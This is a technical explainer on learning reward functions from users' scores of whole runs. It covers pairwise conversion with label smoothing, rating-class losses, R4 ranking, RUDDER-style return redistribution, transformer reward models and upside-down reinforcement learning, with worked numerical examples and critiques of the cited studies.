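A value of 1 for each step in the third lane and −0.1 for each fast step fits all four scores perfectly. An agent trained on these values has a reason to slow down, although the user never asked for that.

A separate constant for each session doesn't solve the problem here, because the speed and the session changed together. A shift of −1 with no dislike of speed fits the scores just as well as a dislike of speed with no shift. The user has to score a slow drive again in the second session to separate the two explanations. If the drive with four steps in the third lane now gets a 3, the shift explains the whole difference. A constant also can't correct for a user who stretches the scale, for example by deducting two points for a fault when they previously deducted one.

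A cruder method gives every step of a run the same reward, based on the run's score. Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026), in *From Words To Rewards*, tested it on an agent that had to follow a hidden path across a grid, with exact feedback from a program. After four runs, agents given a correct label for every step made less than half as many errors as agents whose scores were spread evenly over the steps. A quarter of the agents with step labels followed the path perfectly, and none of the others did. Fitting step rewards to add up to each run's score would not have helped much, since four runs give only four equations.

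### Turning scores into pairs

Liu and colleagues use scores only to decide which of two runs is better. They fit the network with the same model that Christiano and colleagues use for comparisons, known as the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which the probability that run $i$ is better than run $j$ depends on the difference between their predicted returns. If the user scored run $i$ higher, the simplest target for this probability is 1. But small differences between scores are often mistakes, so Liu and colleagues use *label smoothing*, which moves the target away from certainty. The amount of smoothing depends on the two scores:

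$$\alpha = \frac{1}{(|s_i - s_j| + 2)^2}, \qquad \text{target} = 1 - \frac{\alpha}{2}$$

| Scores | $\alpha$ | Target | Difference in returns that gives this target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 3 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 4.6 |
| 8 and 7.5 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 2.4 |
| Almost equal | 0.25 | 0.875 | 1.9 |

Liu and colleagues write that the target approaches 0.5 when scores are similar, but with this formula it never falls below 0.875. That minimum is too high for close scores. For the user whose repeated scores had a random error of 0.45 points, a run scored 8 would really be better than one scored 7.5 only about 78% of the time.

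The targets are also inconsistent with each other. The target difference in returns for a half-point gap in scores is 2.4, so the ten such gaps between 3 and 8 would add up to 24, but the target for comparing 8 with 3 directly is 4.6. The network can only fit these targets approximately, so its returns reflect the order of the scores better than their spacing.

Training can also leave out *near ties*, pairs whose scores are almost equal. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) describes a reward function for sepsis treatment that is learned from scores for patients' whole courses of treatment. The training uses only pairs of cases whose scores differ by a minimum amount, and it gives more weight to pairs with larger differences.

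Pairs are useful mainly because they can handle drift. If the learner pairs only runs from the same session, a user who becomes stricter lowers both scores and leaves their order unchanged. In the fast-driving example, both runs in each session's pair have the same speed, so the network learns nothing false about speed.

The 44,850 pairs that can be made from 300 scores contain no more information than the scores themselves, which on a whole-number scale from 0 to 10 is at most about 1,040 bits. If run A scores higher than run B, and B higher than run C, the pair of A and C adds nothing. One mistaken score can also affect 299 pairs. To test the network fairly, the learner should set aside whole runs, because if it set aside random pairs, the network would already have seen their runs in other pairs.

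### How well pairs from scores worked

Liu and colleagues tested their method on two simulated walking robots and two tasks for a robot arm. A program converted each run's true return into a score from 0 to 10. They compared the method with PEBBLE, which learns from comparisons of 50-step clips. Their method did at least as well as PEBBLE on all four tasks, although PEBBLE received more than three times as many labels.

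The saving in a person's time would be smaller. Most of the runs had 300 steps and a comparison showed 100, so three comparisons cover as much behaviour as one score. If the person watches ten steps per second and takes 4 seconds to answer, one score takes 34 seconds and three comparisons take 42.

Liu and colleagues added random noise to the scores and rounded them to half points to imitate human error. They measured the effect with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the noisy scores put all runs in the right order. The correlation was about 0.8 with the weaker noise and 0.65 with the stronger. Without ties, this would mean that about 90% and 83% of pairs of runs were in the right order.

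With the weaker noise, adaptive smoothing beat fixed smoothing and no smoothing on both tasks tested. With the stronger noise, it was still the best on the button-pressing task but did no better than unsmoothed targets on the simulated cheetah. Each result comes from only three training runs. The noise was also independent from run to run, so the tests don't show how well the method works under drift.

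When choosing runs to pair, Liu and colleagues favoured high-scoring ones by making the chance of picking a run proportional to the cube of its score, so a run that scored 8 was eight times as likely to be picked as one that scored 4. Under the weaker noise, this worked significantly better than picking runs at random.

They also showed that scores can teach a personal style. One program gave a robot arm higher scores for pressing a button with the tip of a vertical gripper, and another for pressing it with the gripper's side. The arm learned whichever style earned higher scores. In a small test, human users also taught button-pressing, but this shows only that the method can work with people.

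### Predicting the rating class

White and colleagues treat ratings as classes, such as "bad", "ok" and "good". Their loss compares the class the user chose with the probability the model assigns to each class.

1. The learner rescales the predicted returns so that the lowest in the data becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The rescaled return is $\tilde R$.
2. It sets boundaries between the classes to match the user's proportions. If the user rated ten clips and called three bad, four ok and three good, the boundary between bad and ok lies halfway between the third- and fourth-lowest predicted returns.
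3. It gives class $i$, between boundaries $\bar R_i$ and $\bar R_{i+1}$, the probability

$$Q(i) = \frac{e^{-k(\tilde R - \bar R_i)(\tilde R - \bar R_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-k(\tilde R - \bar R_j)(\tilde R - \bar R_{j+1})}}$$

The number $k$ sets how reliable the ratings are assumed to be. With boundaries at 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, $k = 30$ and a return of 0.5, the exponents for the three classes are −3, 1.2 and −3, which gives the middle class a probability of 0.97. At a return of 0.35, close to the boundary at 0.3, that probability falls to 0.74. The loss is $-\log Q$ for the class the user chose, so it is large when the model gave that class a low probability.

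Because the boundaries follow the proportions of the user's ratings, they can be set without specifying in advance what the user considers good. But the method treats the user's standards as constant across all the ratings, so drift in those standards still causes errors.

The probability of a middle class is highest when the return lies at the centre of the class. White and colleagues write that this is true of every class, but the probability of the top class keeps rising as the return rises, and that of the bottom class keeps rising as the return falls. In the example, the top class has a probability of 0.96 at its centre, where the return is 0.85, and 0.998 at a return of 1. Training therefore keeps raising the returns of the best clips and lowering those of the worst, while it pulls the returns of clips in each middle class together. That pull suits a user who sees no difference among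 "ok" clips, but it can erase real differences that the scale was too coarse to record.

White and colleagues used a program to rate clips of two simulated robots, and compared learning from these ratings with learning from comparisons between clips. For Walker, a two-legged robot, 1,000 ratings with five or six classes worked better than 1,000 comparisons. For Quadruped, which has four legs, 2,000 ratings with two or three classes worked better than 2,000 comparisons. More classes improved the results for Walker and worsened them for Quadruped, so using one scale for both robots could have lost the advantage on one of them. Each comparison covered two clips, so the learner trained on comparisons received twice as much labelled behaviour.

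### Repairing the class loss

Early in training, most clips are bad. If 90% of the ratings are "bad" and the learner trains on random batches of 16 clips, almost one batch in five contains only clips rated "bad". If the learner sets the class boundaries separately for each batch, it assigns the whole range of returns to the "bad" class in those batches.

In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that when some classes are much rarer than others, the network can learn to predict the most common class for everything. They put clips from every class into each batch and gave rare classes more weight. They also replaced the cross-entropy loss with mean absolute error, which reduces the effect of wrong labels. If a clip is mislabeled and the model gives the wrong label a probability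 of 0.001, the cross-entropy loss is 6.9, ten times the loss for a label with a probability of 0.5. With absolute error, the loss is only about twice as large.

Luu and colleagues had Gemini, Google's AI model, rate the agent's behaviour from images. Their results therefore support the repairs but don't show what people's ratings would be like. The team also found ordinary label smoothing ineffective, probably because they couldn't estimate how many labels were wrong.

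The choice of $k$ also matters. In *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Rose, White and colleagues (2025) tried values from 0.1 to 10 on three simulated robots, each with two classes and with six. A value of 1 gave the best average in four of the six cases. In the earlier example, $k = 1$ would reduce the probability of the middle class from 0.97 to 0.37, so the model would treat ratings as barely better than guesses.

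Rose and colleagues also tested an alternative formula for the class probabilities, based on the distance from the centre of each class. It matches the original if all classes are equally wide, and otherwise favours narrow classes. Changing the network's activation function (the curve that each unit applies to its input) more than doubled the cheetah's result with two classes, from 130 to almost 300. The experiments used a program's ratings and few training runs, and Rose and colleagues describe them as work in progress. With two classes, the walker averaged above 830 for every value of $k$, but only 564 in the dropout test with no dropout. Other details of the set-up therefore mattered at least as much as $k$.

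The class loss also ignores how far apart the ratings are. If the user chose the top class, predicting the class just below can give the same loss as predicting the bottom one. Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, therefore combine the class loss with a squared error. They first convert each rating to a target return with a logarithm, so that large values don't dominate. For a 50-step clip and six classes, their formula gives targets of about 0, 3.3, 3.9, 4.3, 4.6 and 4.8. The gap between the two worst classes is almost 15 times the gap between the two best, so the squared error does little to distinguish good from very good behaviour.

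The learner adjusts the weights of the two losses during training and relies more on whichever is smaller. The size of a loss is a questionable measure of its reliability, since the two losses have different units. In simulations with 2,000 ratings, the combination beat the original class loss in all six environments and usually beat either of its two losses alone. With a suitable number of classes, it even beat an agent trained on the true reward, but that number was chosen as the best of five after seeing the results, which favours the new method.

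Another paper by the same group uses ratings to train the policy directly. In *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025), the agent still maximises a learned reward, but a penalty pushes it away from runs outside the top class. The penalty depends on the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Its weight is 1 for the worst class and halves with each class above it. (The printed formula has the wrong sign for this purpose, because it subtracts the divergence from a quantity that the agent maximises, which would draw the agent towards bad runs.)

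The penalty improved the average result in 22 of 24 combinations of environment and number of classes. The largest gain, 226% for Quadruped with five classes, is doubtful because the result and its error are identical to those for Walker with four classes. Quadruped's gains with four and six classes were about 54%. The penalty is also risky when applied to whole runs, because a bad drive can consist mostly of good steps, and the penalty pushes the agent away from those too.

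### Ranking one run from each class

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* introduces a method called R4 that needs no class boundaries. At each training step, the learner picks one run from each class, ranks the runs by predicted return and compares the ranks with the classes. Suppose a bad, an ok and a good run belong to classes 0, 1 and 2, and their predicted returns are 3, 2 and 6. Their ranks are then 1, 0 and 2, and the loss is

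$$\frac{(1-0)^2 + (0-1)^2 + (2-2)^2}{3} = 0.67$$

The loss falls to zero once the ok run has a higher return than the bad one. Ordinary ranks jump when two returns swap places and stay constant otherwise, so they can't indicate how to adjust the network slightly. R4 uses *soft ranks*, which change gradually with the returns.

Every class appears once in each ranking, so common classes can't outnumber rare ones. However, if a class contains only one run, that run appears in every ranking, and a mistake in its rating affects all of them. Some participants in the human study used a class only once.

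If the ratings contain no mistakes, R4's loss is zero for exactly those reward functions that rank every higher-rated run above every lower-rated one. The class loss of White and colleagues lacks this property and can rule out the user's true reward function. But R4's guarantee covers only the order of the rated runs. If speed and lane always change together in the data, R4 can't determine which one the user cares about.

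In simulations, R4 competed with the original class loss and with three methods that learn from comparisons (PEBBLE, SURF and QPA). Each method received the same number of labels in a task, and each comparison covered two clips. The table gives the average true return at the end of training:

| Task | R4 | Class loss | Best comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 737 | 77 | 627 |
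| Walker, standing | 594 | 239 | 293 |
| Cheetah, running | 748 | 111 | 502 |
| Quadruped, walking | 501 | 438 | 142 |
| Quadruped, running | 451 | 467 | 215 |
| Humanoid, standing | 537 | 5 | 30 |

R4 had the highest average in five of the six tasks, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports that R4 learned significantly faster than all four rivals in three tasks, but its tables support this only for the humanoid by the paper's own threshold. The simulated rater also used up to 17 classes at first, with a separate class for each small improvement of a struggling robot, and few people could rate that finely.

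In a simpler test with a fixed set of ratings, R4 learned significantly faster than the class loss in two of three tasks and ended with a better result in the third. R4 was also much less sensitive to errors in the ratings. When the researchers moved 80% of the ratings up or down by one class at random, R4 did about as well as the class loss did with 10% moved. These random errors cancel out on average, unlike those of a user who gradually becomes stricter.

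The study with eight people gives better evidence. Participants rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, a hopping robot, or both, using their own scales of 4 to 12 classes. The researchers then fitted a reward function with each loss to 100 ratings per person and task. The hopping robot reached an average return of 1,410 with R4 and 724 with the class loss. The arm averaged −28 and −45 (higher is better). Both differences were statistically significant. Both losses were used on the same ratings, so the participants' skill can't explain the gap. The arm's clips were complete runs of 50 steps, so the arm result applies directly to whole-run ratings, at least for short runs.

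### When scores do better than comparisons

Results on the simulated cheetah show why studies disagree about whether ratings or comparisons are better. The agent reached 111 with ratings and the class loss, 502 with the best comparison method, and 748 with ratings and R4. An experiment would have favored comparisons if its only rating method were the class loss, but ratings if it were R4.

Scores have the clearest advantage over choices between pairs of runs when the runs differ widely in quality and the user applies a steady scale. A score then places each run relative to all the others, and the user has to watch only one run per answer. Scores also show whether behaviour is acceptable at all, while a choice between two bad runs doesn't reveal that both are bad. Most simulations favour scores further, because a program gives them by a fixed standard, without the effects of human fatigue.

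Comparisons become more useful once most runs are good. If a user rates 50 runs in a row as "good", the ratings don't show which is best, but comparisons can still rank them. White and colleagues suggest starting with ratings for quick progress and then using comparisons to refine the result. Luu and colleagues add that comparisons suffer less from class imbalance, but they also cite earlier work in which AI models often invented a preference when asked to compare two similar runs.

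If a user scores 300 runs in six half-hour sessions, pairing runs only within a session is a sensible precaution. Fifty runs per session still give 7,350 pairs, all of which train the same network. R4 could also draw each ranking from a single session. Squared error works better when the score is close to a count, such as the number of steps in a lane, and repeated runs show that the user's scale is stable. If most runs reach the top class before the sessions are over, the user could spend the last session comparing those runs. Half an hour allows only about 28 comparisons, so the learner should choose pairs whose order it can't yet predict.

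## Spreading a score over the steps with sequence models

The reward networks described so far give a step the same reward wherever it comes in the run. This doesn't work for a user whose opinion of a step depends on what came before it. Suppose a user wants a delivery robot to pass a checkpoint, gives 1 to every run that does so at least once, and gives 0 to the rest. Three runs visit the checkpoint zero, one and four times, and score 0, 1 and 1. If each visit has the same value $\theta$, least squares gives

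$$\theta = \frac{1 \times 1 + 4 \times 1}{1^2 + 4^2} \approx 0.29$$

The model then predicts 0.29 for one visit and 1.18 for four, so an agent trained on it is rewarded for staying at the checkpoint.

A reward is *Markovian* if it depends only on the current state and action, and *non-Markovian* if it also depends on earlier steps. One way to handle a non-Markovian reward is to add the missing fact to the state, such as a number that is 1 once the robot has passed the checkpoint. A designer or a language model could propose such features from the user's description, and least squares would find their weights. If nobody knows which fact matters, the learner can use a *sequence model*, a network that reads the run in order and keeps a memory of earlier steps.

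### Rewarding changes in the predicted score

The best-known method of this kind is RUDDER (Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards), from Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*. A network reads the run one step at a time and predicts the final score after each step. The reward for a step is the change in that prediction:

$$r_t = \hat g_t - \hat g_{t-1}$$

where $\hat g_t$ is the prediction after step $t$, and the prediction before the first step counts as 0. For a run of five steps, this could give:

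| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted final score | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Reward | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The rewards add up to the last prediction, 5, because every earlier prediction is added once and subtracted once. Replacing one final score with rewards for the steps is called *return redistribution*.

The method can credit different steps than a reward network does. The ten-step drive, for example, enters the third lane with a lane change at step 3, leaves it with another at step 8, and scores 5. A reward network that fits the scores gives 1 to each of the five steps in the lane, and the reinforcement learning algorithm then has to learn that the first lane change made them possible. With RUDDER, the predicted score might start at 2, rise to 6 at the first lane change, and fall to 5 at the second. The first lane change then immediately gets a reward of 4,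 and the second gets a reward of −1.

The ideal prediction is the *Q-value*, the expected return after taking an action in a state and then following the current policy. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that if each step's expected reward equals the change in Q-value from the previous step, the expected sum of all later rewards is zero. The agent can then choose the action with the highest immediate reward, without estimating later rewards.

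In practice the predictions contain errors, and any change in the error from one prediction to the next becomes a false reward. If the errors in consecutive predictions were independent, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the error in each reward would have a standard deviation of about 0.42 points. Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue that a network with a memory produces smaller false rewards, because consecutive predictions use the same stored information and their errors largely cancel.

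### A memory that doesn't fade

RUDDER uses an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that stores numbers in *memory cells* while it reads a sequence. At each step, a cell's content $c$ changes according to

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,z_t$$

Here $z_t$ is new information from the current step. The *input gate* $i_t$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of it enters the cell. The *forget gate* $f_t$ sets how much of the old content remains, so a value of 1 keeps all of it. An *output gate* controls how much of the cell's content the rest of the network receives.

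RUDDER fixes the forget gate at 1. If it were 0.95, only about 8% of a stored value would remain after 50 steps. The training signal would shrink in the same way as it passed back through the cell, so the network would learn mainly from the last few steps. With the gate at 1, an error in the final prediction reaches every step at full strength. A fading memory could also produce false rewards. If a stored 3 faded to 2.85, the prediction could fall by 0.15 on a step where nothing happened.

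A cell that forgets nothing can drift because small additions accumulate over a long run. Arjona-Medina and colleagues counter this by starting the input gate almost closed. In their Atari experiments, the gate initially let in less than 1% of the new information. The network therefore stores almost nothing by default, and its prediction changes only at events it has learned are important.

Even a perfect memory doesn't help assign credit if the network can predict the score without it. Suppose an agent needs a key to open a door, and every state shows whether the agent has the key. The network can predict the score from the last state alone, so the step at which the agent picked up the key may get no credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this *explaining away*. To prevent it, they give the network the differences between consecutive states. The key then appears in the input only when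 the agent picks it up, so the network has to remember that step to predict the score.

### How the network learns to predict early

If only the final prediction counted, the network could wait until the end of the run and give the whole score to the last step. The main loss has exactly this weakness. It is the squared error of the final prediction, where $g$ is the score:

$$L_m = (g - \hat g_T)^2$$

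An auxiliary loss $L_c$ is the average squared error of the predictions after all the steps. The table compares three networks on a run that scores 5:

| Predictions | Rewards | $L_m$ | $L_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 | 0 | 20 |
| 0, 0, 3, 3, 5 | 0, 0, 3, 0, 2 | 0 | 11.6 |
| 0, 0, 5, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 5, 0, 0 | 0 | 10 |

The main loss is the same for all three, but $L_c$ is lower when the network detects the important event earlier. Over many runs, $L_c$ is lowest when each prediction equals the average score of runs that look the same so far. If half the runs that look like this one after step 3 score 5 and the other half score 1, the best prediction is 3. A well-trained network therefore starts near the average score of all runs, not at 0. The first step receives that average whatever the agent does, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice of action.

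Another auxiliary loss, $L_e$, concerns an extra output that forecasts what the network's own prediction will be ten steps later. This gives the network another reason to store important events early. The total is

$$L = L_m + \tfrac{1}{10}(L_c + L_e)$$

For Atari games, Arjona-Medina and colleagues added further tasks, including forecasting the points the game would award over the next 10 and 50 frames. A user who gives only a final score supplies no such points, so Palattuparambil and colleagues kept just the three losses above, with a forecast three steps ahead, when they used RUDDER to infer a user's preference. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026), a study of delayed rewards, describes a simpler version with only $L_m$ and $L_c$.

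### What return equivalence guarantees

Two reward functions are *return-equivalent* if every policy has the same expected return under both, so they have the same best policies. Redistribution produces a return-equivalent reward function if the new rewards of each run add up exactly to its original score. When the network's final prediction is wrong, RUDDER adds a correction at the end of the run. For example, if the rewards add up to 5 but the score was 6, the agent receives one more point.

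With this correction, even a badly misplaced reward leaves the best policy unchanged, although the agent may take much longer to find it. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) applies the same principle to conversations. Each turn receives a reward if it raises an estimate of how well the conversation is going, and the last turn receives the final result minus the rewards already given.

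The correction requires a true score for every run the agent trains on. A video game provides one automatically, but a user who has scored 300 runs will not score the next 10,000. On those runs, the rewards add up to the network's prediction, and the guarantee no longer applies. The agent then learns to maximise the score the network predicts the user would give, as it does with an ordinary reward network.

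The guarantee also depends on late rewards counting as much as early ones. Many algorithms *discount* later rewards. With a discount of 1% per step, 5 points at the end of a 50-step run are worth about 3 at the start, so moving those points to earlier steps changes the run's total value and can change which policy is best.

### How well RUDDER worked

Arjona-Medina and colleagues first tested RUDDER on small tasks designed to expose the weaknesses of other methods. In one, an agent makes 20 moves on a grid, and only the first two matter. Moving up and then right loses 50 points immediately but earns 150 at the end, while any other start earns 50 immediately and nothing later. When the reward came six steps late, RUDDER solved the task after about 1,000 runs, compared with 14,720 for Q(λ), a standard method that passes value estimates back along the run. When the delay was 20 steps, RUDDER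 needed slightly more runs, while Q(λ) needed 186,874.

RUDDER solved some of these tasks while its predictions early in the run were still poor. Training first improved the predictions near the end, where the score is easier to predict, and this was enough to make the network store the important early events.

The results on 52 Atari games were more mixed. Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and compared it with PPO alone. RUDDER had the higher final score in 29 games and PPO alone in 23. They highlighted four games in which points arrive between 122 and 272 frames after the first action that leads to them. RUDDER did much better in all four, but in some other games it did much worse:

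| Game | PPO alone | PPO with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56 | 192 |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 |
| Hero | 32,383 | 15,068 |
| Gopher | 102,916 | 23,367 |

The scores are averages over only three training runs. In Bowling, the redistributed reward went to the moves that steered the ball towards the pins. In Hero, Arjona-Medina and colleagues found that false rewards had caused the failure. A safeguard also reduced the influence of the redistributed reward when the network's final prediction was inaccurate, and ignored it if the error exceeded a fifth of the maximum. This safeguard too requires the true score of each run.

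RUDDER works best when rewards arrive late, as they always do when a user scores only complete runs. But in each Atari experiment, the points came from the game itself, over 200 million frames. The results show that the method can find the important steps when feedback is almost unlimited, but they don't show whether it can do so with a few hundred scores from a person.

### Giving each step its own reward

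A sequence model can also output a reward for each step directly. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, treat the run as a bag of steps with one label for the whole bag. Learning about the items from labels on bags is known as *multiple-instance learning*. They assume that the score is

$$G = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t)$$

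where $h$ is a hidden memory and $\delta$ is the rule that updates it after each step. In the checkpoint example, $h$ could count visits, and $R$ could be 1 only when the count reaches one. The learner fits both $R$ and $\delta$ by minimising the squared error in the run's score.

They compared four models on tasks in which the state leaves out something that affects the reward. In the Key task, an agent has to enter one zone to collect a key before a treasure zone gives it any reward, but the state contains only the agent's position. A program supplied the scores. The table gives the average squared errors on new runs:

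| Model | Error in run scores | Error in step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.76 | 0.011 |
| LSTM that predicts the score, with rewards from the changes | 0.36 | 0.010 |
| LSTM that outputs step rewards | 0.49 | 0.002 |
| The same, with direct access to the current step | 0.39 | 0.001 |

The LSTM that predicts the score had the lowest error on whole runs, but its step rewards were about ten times less accurate than the best model's and hardly better than those of the network with no memory. A low error on whole runs is therefore weak evidence that a model assigns credit to the right steps.

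This isn't a fair test of RUDDER, though. The LSTM calculated rewards from changes in prediction, as RUDDER does, but it was trained only on its final prediction, without a loss like $L_c$ to make the intermediate predictions meaningful. The measure of accuracy also suits the other models better. In the Key task, RUDDER aims to reward the agent for picking up the key, but the true reward function gives nothing until the agent reaches the treasure. Even an ideal redistribution would therefore count as an error.

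The agents' behaviour is better evidence. Early and colleagues also changed the lunar-landing game so that the craft had to land, stay on the pad for 50 steps, then take off and hover. Agents trained on any of the three LSTM models learned to land, but only those trained on the LSTM with direct access to the current step reliably learned to hover.

These agents received the model's memory as well as its rewards. If the reward depends on whether the agent has a key, an agent that sees only its position can't tell which zone to visit next. Agents that received the true rewards but not the missing information did poorly. Designers who add a memory to a reward model could easily overlook that the policy may need it too.

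The best model also tolerated random mistakes in the scores. The researchers generally had to swap scores among at least 30% of the runs before this model did as badly as the network with no memory did on correct scores. Swapped scores resemble careless labelling more than a user whose standards drift. The researchers also limited each memory to two numbers because they knew in advance that two would be enough.

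### Cheaper and less certain ways to divide a score

Reward networks without a memory can be slow to train on long runs, because each update adds up the rewards of every step. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes a shortcut called *randomised return decomposition*, which Ren and colleagues published in 2022. The learner picks a random subset of the steps and fits their rewards to the score of the whole run. For a 50-step run that scores 10, it might pick ten steps whose predicted rewards total 1.5. Multiplying this total by five gives an estimate of 7.5 for the whole run, which training moves towards 10.

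The shortcut favours equal rewards within a run. Suppose a ten-step drive spends five steps in the third lane and scores 5, and the learner estimates the score from five steps picked at random. If the network correctly gives 1 to each step in the lane and 0 to the others, the estimate depends on which steps are picked, and its average squared error is about 2.8. The estimate is always 5 if the network gives 0.5 to every step. Only drives with different amounts of time in the lane push the network towards the correct rewards. The method therefore lies between fitting each step's reward by least squares and spreading the score evenly. Larger subsets bring it closer to least squares.

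*Likelihood Reward Redistribution* (Xiao and Jiao, 2025) also estimates how uncertain each step's reward is, by having the network output a probability distribution instead of a single number. Training chooses the distributions that make the observed scores most likely, comparing each step's reward with what remains of the score after subtracting the rewards of the other steps. If the distributions are normal with equal variance, this reduces to ordinary squared error. On simulated control tasks, the method learned faster and produced better policies than existing methods. The uncertainty estimates could also help a designer choose which runs the user should score next, although the simulator gave the scores in those tasks.

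### Weighing the steps with a transformer

An LSTM has to squeeze everything it remembers into a fixed set of cells. A *transformer* instead keeps a separate representation of every step and uses *attention*, a calculation that sets how much each step contributes to the result. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, used one to learn from people's comparisons of short segments. The model gives a segment the value

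$$\sum_t w_t\,\hat r_t$$

where the reward $\hat r_t$ depends on the steps up to $t$, and the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole segment. The weights add up to 1. The probability that a person prefers one segment to another then depends on the difference between their values, as in the usual model of comparisons.

The weights let the model represent judgements that sums cannot. The run in the peak-end example has step values of −2, −2, −8 and −3. With half the weight on the worst step and half on the last, its value is −5.5, which is the score a user who follows the peak-end rule would give.

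When an agent trains on the model, however, it receives the rewards $\hat r_t$ without the weights. If the weights describe a bias in the user's memory, dropping them removes the bias, and the agent sees the true total of −15. But if a step had a high weight because it mattered more to the user, the agent loses that information. Comparisons alone don't show which explanation is correct.

Kim and colleagues collected comparisons from real people and used the same ones to train three kinds of reward model. An algorithm then learned a policy from a fixed set of recorded runs, with rewards from one of the models or from the task itself. The table shows the average results (higher is better):

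| Reward model | Maze navigation | Simulated walking and hopping | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 20.2 | 62.4 | 72.8 |
| LSTM | 24.3 | 71.0 | 68.7 |
| Preference Transformer | 49.4 | 83.7 | 74.7 |
| True task reward | 58.8 | 84.4 | 78.6 |

The transformer had the best average of the three learned models in every group, but its advantage varied widely. It more than doubled the result in the mazes but gained only two points over the model with no memory on the robot arm. In the walking and hopping tasks, about 86% of its gain over that model came from one of the four datasets. The LSTM did worse than the model with no memory on the robot arm, so reading steps in order doesn't always help.

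These results are the most relevant to human feedback, but the people compared segments and did not score whole runs. Tang and colleagues designed a transformer for *bagged rewards*, in which each segment of a run has one total reward and the model divides it among the steps. This is closer to the segment scores suggested for long runs. Du and colleagues describe the work as mostly empirical, without theoretical guarantees.

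### Accurate predictions, wrong credit

A sequence model can predict every score perfectly and still reward a step that has no effect on the score. Suppose half of all drives change into the third lane and score 6, and the other half stay in the second lane and score 0. The agent always speeds up one step before it changes lanes, and never speeds up otherwise. The predictions for a drive that changes lanes are then:

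| | Start | Speeds up | Changes lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted score | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Reward | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Speeding up earns 3 points and the lane change earns nothing, although the user cares only about the lane. The predictions are as accurate as possible and would be equally accurate on new drives by the same agent. The loss $L_c$ encourages this mistake because it is lower when the prediction rises at the earliest sign of a good score, whether or not that sign caused the score.

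The mistake matters once the agent changes its behaviour. An agent trained on these rewards may speed up in the second lane and stay there. The network has not been trained on such a drive, so it may still predict 6 when the user would give 0. RUDDER's correction subtracts the 6 points at the end only if the user scores that drive; otherwise the agent keeps them.

More varied drives fix this, as they do for a simple regression. If the data also contain cars that speed up and stay in the second lane, and as many that change lanes without speeding up, speeding up no longer helps predict the score. The prediction stays at 3 when the car speeds up and rises to 6 only at the lane change, so the lane change gets the credit. A designer can also test for false credit before the agent is in use by changing one step of a run and checking how the rewards change.

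### Is a sequence model worth its labels?

Kim and colleagues ran the only experiments described here that used labels from people. Programs supplied the scores for RUDDER, the multiple-instance models, and the 2,000 runs that Palattuparambil and colleagues used.

An LSTM with 64 memory cells, the size that Palattuparambil and colleagues used, has thousands of adjustable weights, so it can memorise 300 scored runs. A regression with one value per lane has only a few unknowns, so fitting it to the same 300 scores can average out the user's errors.

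*RREDCoT* (2026) applies RUDDER's rule to a language model's written reasoning, giving each segment credit for how much it changes the expected result. If the correct answers are known, the language model can supply this expectation as the probability of reaching one of them from that point, so no separate predictor has to be trained. If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.7 after one segment, that segment gets a credit of 0.5. A user's satisfaction with a drive has no known correct answer, so a robot or a car would still need a predictor trained on scores.

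The user's scores can show whether the model needs a memory. A learner could fit a simple regression and a sequence model to 240 of the 300 runs, then compare their predictions for the other 60. If repeated runs suggest that the user's scores have a random error of 0.45 points, even a perfect model would have an average squared error of about 0.2 on the 60 runs. If the regression's error is close to 0.2, a sequence model could barely improve on it. If the regression's error is much higher, and especially if the user gives different scores to runs with the same steps in a different order, a model with a memory is worth trying.

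## Asking a sequence model for high-scoring behaviour

A learner can also skip the reward function and train a network to predict the agent's action from the state and the score the run received. The network is then given a high score to produce the actions that go with it. This is *supervised learning*, in which a network learns to reproduce known answers, here the recorded actions.

### Scores as commands

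Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) named one version of this idea upside-down reinforcement learning in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*. Their network takes a state and a command, which includes a desired return and the number of steps in which to earn it, and outputs an action. An ordinary value network instead predicts the return from a state and an action.

The commands used in training describe what recorded runs achieved. If a run earned 4 points in its last six steps, the network learns to respond to the command "earn 4 points in six steps" with the action that the agent took at the start of those steps. After each step, the trained agent updates its command by subtracting the reward it received from the desired return, and one from the number of steps.

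In a lunar-landing game, the returns an agent achieved closely followed the returns requested in its commands, with a correlation of about 0.98. Training was unreliable when the command was just another input to the network, so Srivastava and colleagues used the command to control some of the network's internal weights.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, used a transformer that reads the recent part of a run as the sequence

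$$\hat R_1, s_1, a_1, \hat R_2, s_2, a_2, \ldots$$

where $\hat R_t$ is the *return-to-go*, the sum of the rewards from step $t$ to the end. The network learns to predict each action from everything before it. To use it, a designer chooses the first return-to-go, and the agent lowers it by each reward it receives.

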